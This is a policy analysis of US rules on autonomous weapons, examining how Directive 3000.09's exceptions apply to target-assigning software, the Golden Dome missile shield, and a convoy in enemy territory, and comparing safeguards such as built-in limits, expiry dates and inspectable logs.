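CSIS argues that the rules wrongly focus on individual weapons instead of the software that commands them. The test in Directive 3000.09 is whether a weapon can select and engage targets without further human input, and people usually apply it to the drone or missile that does the damage. But software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike performs the same function, even if the weapons it commands have no autonomy.

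Suppose one program controls a gun, a Patriot battery, a ship and a team of interceptor drones. Each weapon fires only when it receives an order naming a target, so each looks semi-autonomous when an official examines it separately. But if the program issues those orders by itself, no person has selected any of the targets.

The directive can be read to cover this arrangement. It defines an operator as a person, so a target chosen by software is not "selected by an operator", and the weapons and the program together would count as an autonomous weapon. But different offices could buy the parts separately without anyone submitting the combination for review.

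Not all assignment software selects targets in this sense. If an operator marks 30 drones as targets and the program only assigns an interceptor to each, the operator has selected the targets. If the program also labels the tracks hostile and adds new ones during the raid, the program is selecting them. Tan describes a case in between, in which a commander approves an attack on a tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. In air defence, if jamming caused a program to lose track of an approved group, the program would have to determine which of the reappearing tracks belonged to that group.

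CSIS wants the directive's definition to cover any agent, whether in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without a person. It also says the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. A narrower rule would cover only software whose output reaches a launcher without a person choosing the target.

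The think tank wants the United States to adopt this software faster, and warns that Russia is learning from autonomous weapons already in combat. It predicts that such software will "soon" operate without a human, but the systems it describes in most detail, such as Ukraine's Delta network, mainly give people a shared picture of the battlefield and help them coordinate.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the US missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is a good test of this argument because its central product is a network. Defense Daily reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, wants to connect Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps interceptors that have probably never worked together. The first large tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

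The full shield does not exist yet. Twelve companies have agreements to build prototype interceptors for use in orbit by 2028. In August, Guetlein warned that work could stop in October if Congress did not continue the funding (Breaking Defense, *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns*, 2026).

In September, Guetlein said that people could approve every engagement in peacetime, and that the system could move towards more automation as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that he didn't say who would control the level of automation. Somebody has to decide when the threat has accelerated, which engagements the software then takes over, and what it does with a track that could be a missile or debris. An adversary who learned the criteria for increasing automation could also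 try to trigger an increase.

Intercepting a missile while its motor is still burning leaves little time for a decision. Suppose the motor burns for 180 seconds, sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track the missile, and an interceptor in orbit needs 100 seconds to reach it. That leaves 35 seconds to decide. The supervisor in the earlier example, who needs 18 seconds per engagement, would have time to check only one missile in a salvo of a hundred.

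An officer could approve all hundred rockets as a group, and the interceptors would probably still count as semi-autonomous. Automatic fire at later launches would also cover rockets that nobody had seen yet.

Some of those rockets could be harmless. Governments and companies made more than 300 orbital launches in 2025, and a rocket carrying a satellite can resemble a missile while its motor burns. If an always-on system wrongly marked 0.5% of 300 launches as attacks, it would fire at one or two harmless rockets a year, possibly with astronauts on board. Using published launch schedules would reduce that number. Keeping the automatic mode off in peacetime would also reduce it, so the rule for switching it on is at least as important as the classifier's accuracy.

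Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest learning from Israel's civil-defence command, whose software can issue a warning within seconds because people wrote and rehearsed the rules beforehand. The comparison supports writing rules early, but a false interception over another country could look like an attack on its space programme, whereas a false warning sends people to shelters.

Golden Dome could also weaken the other limits. A fully automatic national shield would probably need senior review, but many of the Patriot batteries and Aegis ships in the network could qualify for the exception individually. The CSIS argument is strongest for Golden Dome because officials could assemble a national system from exempt parts.

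According to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*, the network's command software could be extended to American forces deployed overseas. It could also be used against more kinds of targets. Air University reports that the general whose command set up the task force to operate Golden Dome also oversees routine interceptions of long-range bombers and other aircraft near North America. Those aircraft carry crews, and fighter pilots normally intercept them without firing. If one program handled both missions, its automatic mode would have to explicitly exclude the bombers.

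### Forty years of automatic guns

The best evidence that a defensive exception can stay contained is the record of close-in guns. Navies have had automatic modes on these guns for more than 40 years without generally authorising weapons to find and attack vehicles or soldiers on their own. Tan reads current American policy as not authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon and knows of no reports to the contrary, although the Pentagon has not said so directly.

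Armed forces sometimes also use less autonomy than a weapon offers. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The type of target also helps to keep the defensive exception separate from such weapons, because an incoming missile's speed and path show that it is attacking, while a parked truck gives no such sign.

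This record is shorter than it looks, because the written exception dates only from 2012. For most of the period since the first automatic guns, software also could not reliably recognise a tank, so there was little autonomous attack for any rule to contain. Israel's Harpy drone was an early autonomous attack weapon, able since the early 1990s to find and destroy radars by their signals, which are unusually distinctive. Autonomous attack therefore appeared where the target was easy to recognise, without a defensive rule first having to loosen.

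The senior review required for weapons outside the exceptions was also untested as of 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either nobody had tried to develop a weapon that needed the review, or the Pentagon had waived it. The review does not cover laboratory research and field experiments, where many of the most autonomous designs were at the time.

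In 2023, a new clause on uncrewed vehicles also widened the exception beyond the familiar case of automatic guns. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy at the time, called that year's changes relatively minor. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, thought the clause made autonomous weapons much easier to use, because in enemy territory almost any weapon could be described as defending the vehicle that carries it.

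The argument is even weaker for slow drones over land, which are much easier to confuse with harmless aircraft. Forty years of firing at missiles over the sea provides little evidence of how often an automatic weapon would make mistakes against Shahed drones over farmland.

### A convoy in enemy territory

Kallenborn's example was a robot dog that carries supplies, has an automatic cannon for self-defence and wanders near enemy tanks. A convoy raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose ten crewed trucks and four uncrewed vehicles drive 60 km into enemy territory. The uncrewed vehicles launch interceptor drones that have a range of 10 km and choose their own targets while an operator watches. The interceptors shoot down the reconnaissance drones observing an assault force 5 km ahead of the convoy.

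The directive has one exception for defending crewed platforms and another for defending uncrewed vehicles. They treat this convoy very differently.

| Limit | Defending the crewed trucks | Defending the uncrewed vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Clearing the air for an assault falls outside it | "Defending" might cover drones that could later direct fire at the vehicles |
| Target | Equipment only, but a helicopter is equipment | The same |
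| Place | "Local" defence, with no distance given | No wording on distance |
| Time | The attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack | No such condition |
| Action | Intercepting an attack | Engaging equipment in defence, perhaps including a launcher |

The last row depends on a small difference in wording. The exception for crewed platforms refers to intercepting attacks, while the one for uncrewed vehicles refers only to engaging materiel targets to defend them. A weapon that fired at a drone's launch truck could arguably meet the exception for uncrewed vehicles but not the one for crewed platforms. A commander could invoke the looser exception just by saying that the interceptors were protecting the four uncrewed vehicles.

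An exception limited to a particular place also covers a larger area when the defensive system moves. A system with a 10 km reach covers about 314 square kilometres at a fixed site, but about 1,500 when it travels 60 km with a convoy. Its operator may know little about who else is flying along the route.

Under both exceptions, the laws of war still apply, an operator must be able to stop an engagement, and the weapon may not select people as targets. It therefore could not automatically attack a drone pilot standing in a field, but it is less clear whether it could attack a truck with the pilot inside. If defending the convoy is only a pretext for supporting the assault, using the weapon falls outside both exceptions and needs senior approval.

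A limit based on the time available would contain the exception better than any of these words. A reconnaissance drone 8 km from the convoy, flying at 100 km/h, would need almost five minutes to reach it. That gives a person time to approve the shot, so the argument for machine speed does not apply.

Suppose the automatic mode could fire only at objects heading for the convoy and less than 60 seconds away. A drone at 50 m/s would reach that limit 3 km away, and an interceptor already in the air could fly out at 300 km/h and meet it almost 2 km from the trucks. The convoy could defend itself automatically, but using the interceptors to clear the air over the assault force would require a person's approval.

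### What each safeguard can verify

A 60-second limit is useful only if somebody can check that the weapon stays within it. The main safeguards differ in what they let an inspector see.

| Safeguard | What an inspector can verify | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limits built into the weapon | That the tested version refuses to fire outside them | Whether an update later removes them |
| Expiry dates | Whether the permission has lapsed | Whether anyone examined the weapon before renewing it |
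| Logs open to inspection | What the weapon fired at, and under which settings | Events that the system did not record or the owner withheld |
| Fresh review after software changes | That someone tested a particular version | Whether weapons in the field run that version |
| Treaty terms | What a state has promised, and perhaps how many launchers it has | Whether a person approved a given shot |

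Built-in limits don't depend on anyone showing restraint during a battle, but a software change can undo them. The Department of Defense requires protection against tampering, and it also requires tests to confirm that AI algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly. The same ability that lets engineers quickly correct a dangerous error also lets an owner quickly widen the target list. A physical stop that prevents a gun from turning towards an airport is harder to remove and easier to inspect than a limit set in software.

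Tight limits on automatic fire can also be dangerous. On 28 January 2024, a one-way attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. A lock that blocked automatic fire whenever a friendly drone was near could have allowed the same result.

The American rule leaves a gap in the review of changing software. A weapon that has passed senior review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially, but an exempt weapon does not as long as its intended use stays within the exception. The exempt weapon must still be retested to confirm that the changes have not weakened its safety features.

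If each version needs about 300 error-free trials, as in the earlier calculation for a 1% error rate, a developer who updates the software every week would need more than 15,000 trials a year to retest every version. Simulation makes that possible, provided it includes the light aircraft and friendly drones that cause mistakes in real use.

Reviewers also need some independence from the people who want the weapon. Vincent reports that under the corrected counter-drone memorandum of November 2026, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of JIATF-401. That task force also coordinates the effort to field counter-drone equipment.

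An expiry date forces someone to make a decision if missing the date has consequences. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2023 directive is valid only for a limited period, and Horowitz said the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel such documents every ten years. But the directive's first version stayed in place for ten years and two months. A stronger design would return the weapon to human-authorised fire on the expiry date unless an official outside the unit renewed its automatic mode.

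Logs can reveal a gradual change that no single review would catch. If the share of targets that an exempt weapon fired at more than 60 seconds before they could have reached the protected site rose from 5% to 40% over a year, the weapon's purpose had probably changed. If the weapon regularly sent a digital fingerprint of its log to an outside body, an inspector could detect any tampering with the log after the fingerprint was sent. The outside body would not have to see the log's contents. But armed forces are reluctant to show such logs even to allies, because the logs reveal where a defence is weak.

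Congress could make the American exception harder to widen by putting it into law. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and could do so in the update that President Trump ordered in June. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, recommends that Congress adopt the revised autonomy rules in legislation once the Pentagon issues them. The Pentagon could not then change the rules on its own, but lawmakers would still need access to test results and logs to know whether commanders were following them.

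Compliance is hardest to verify under a treaty, because a launcher looks the same from outside whether or not a person approves each shot. Timing occasionally shows that no one did. If a weapon fires half a second after its target appears from behind a hill, nobody can have approved that shot. But if it fires after 20 seconds, an observer cannot tell whether an officer was checking the track or the software was waiting for the target to come into range.
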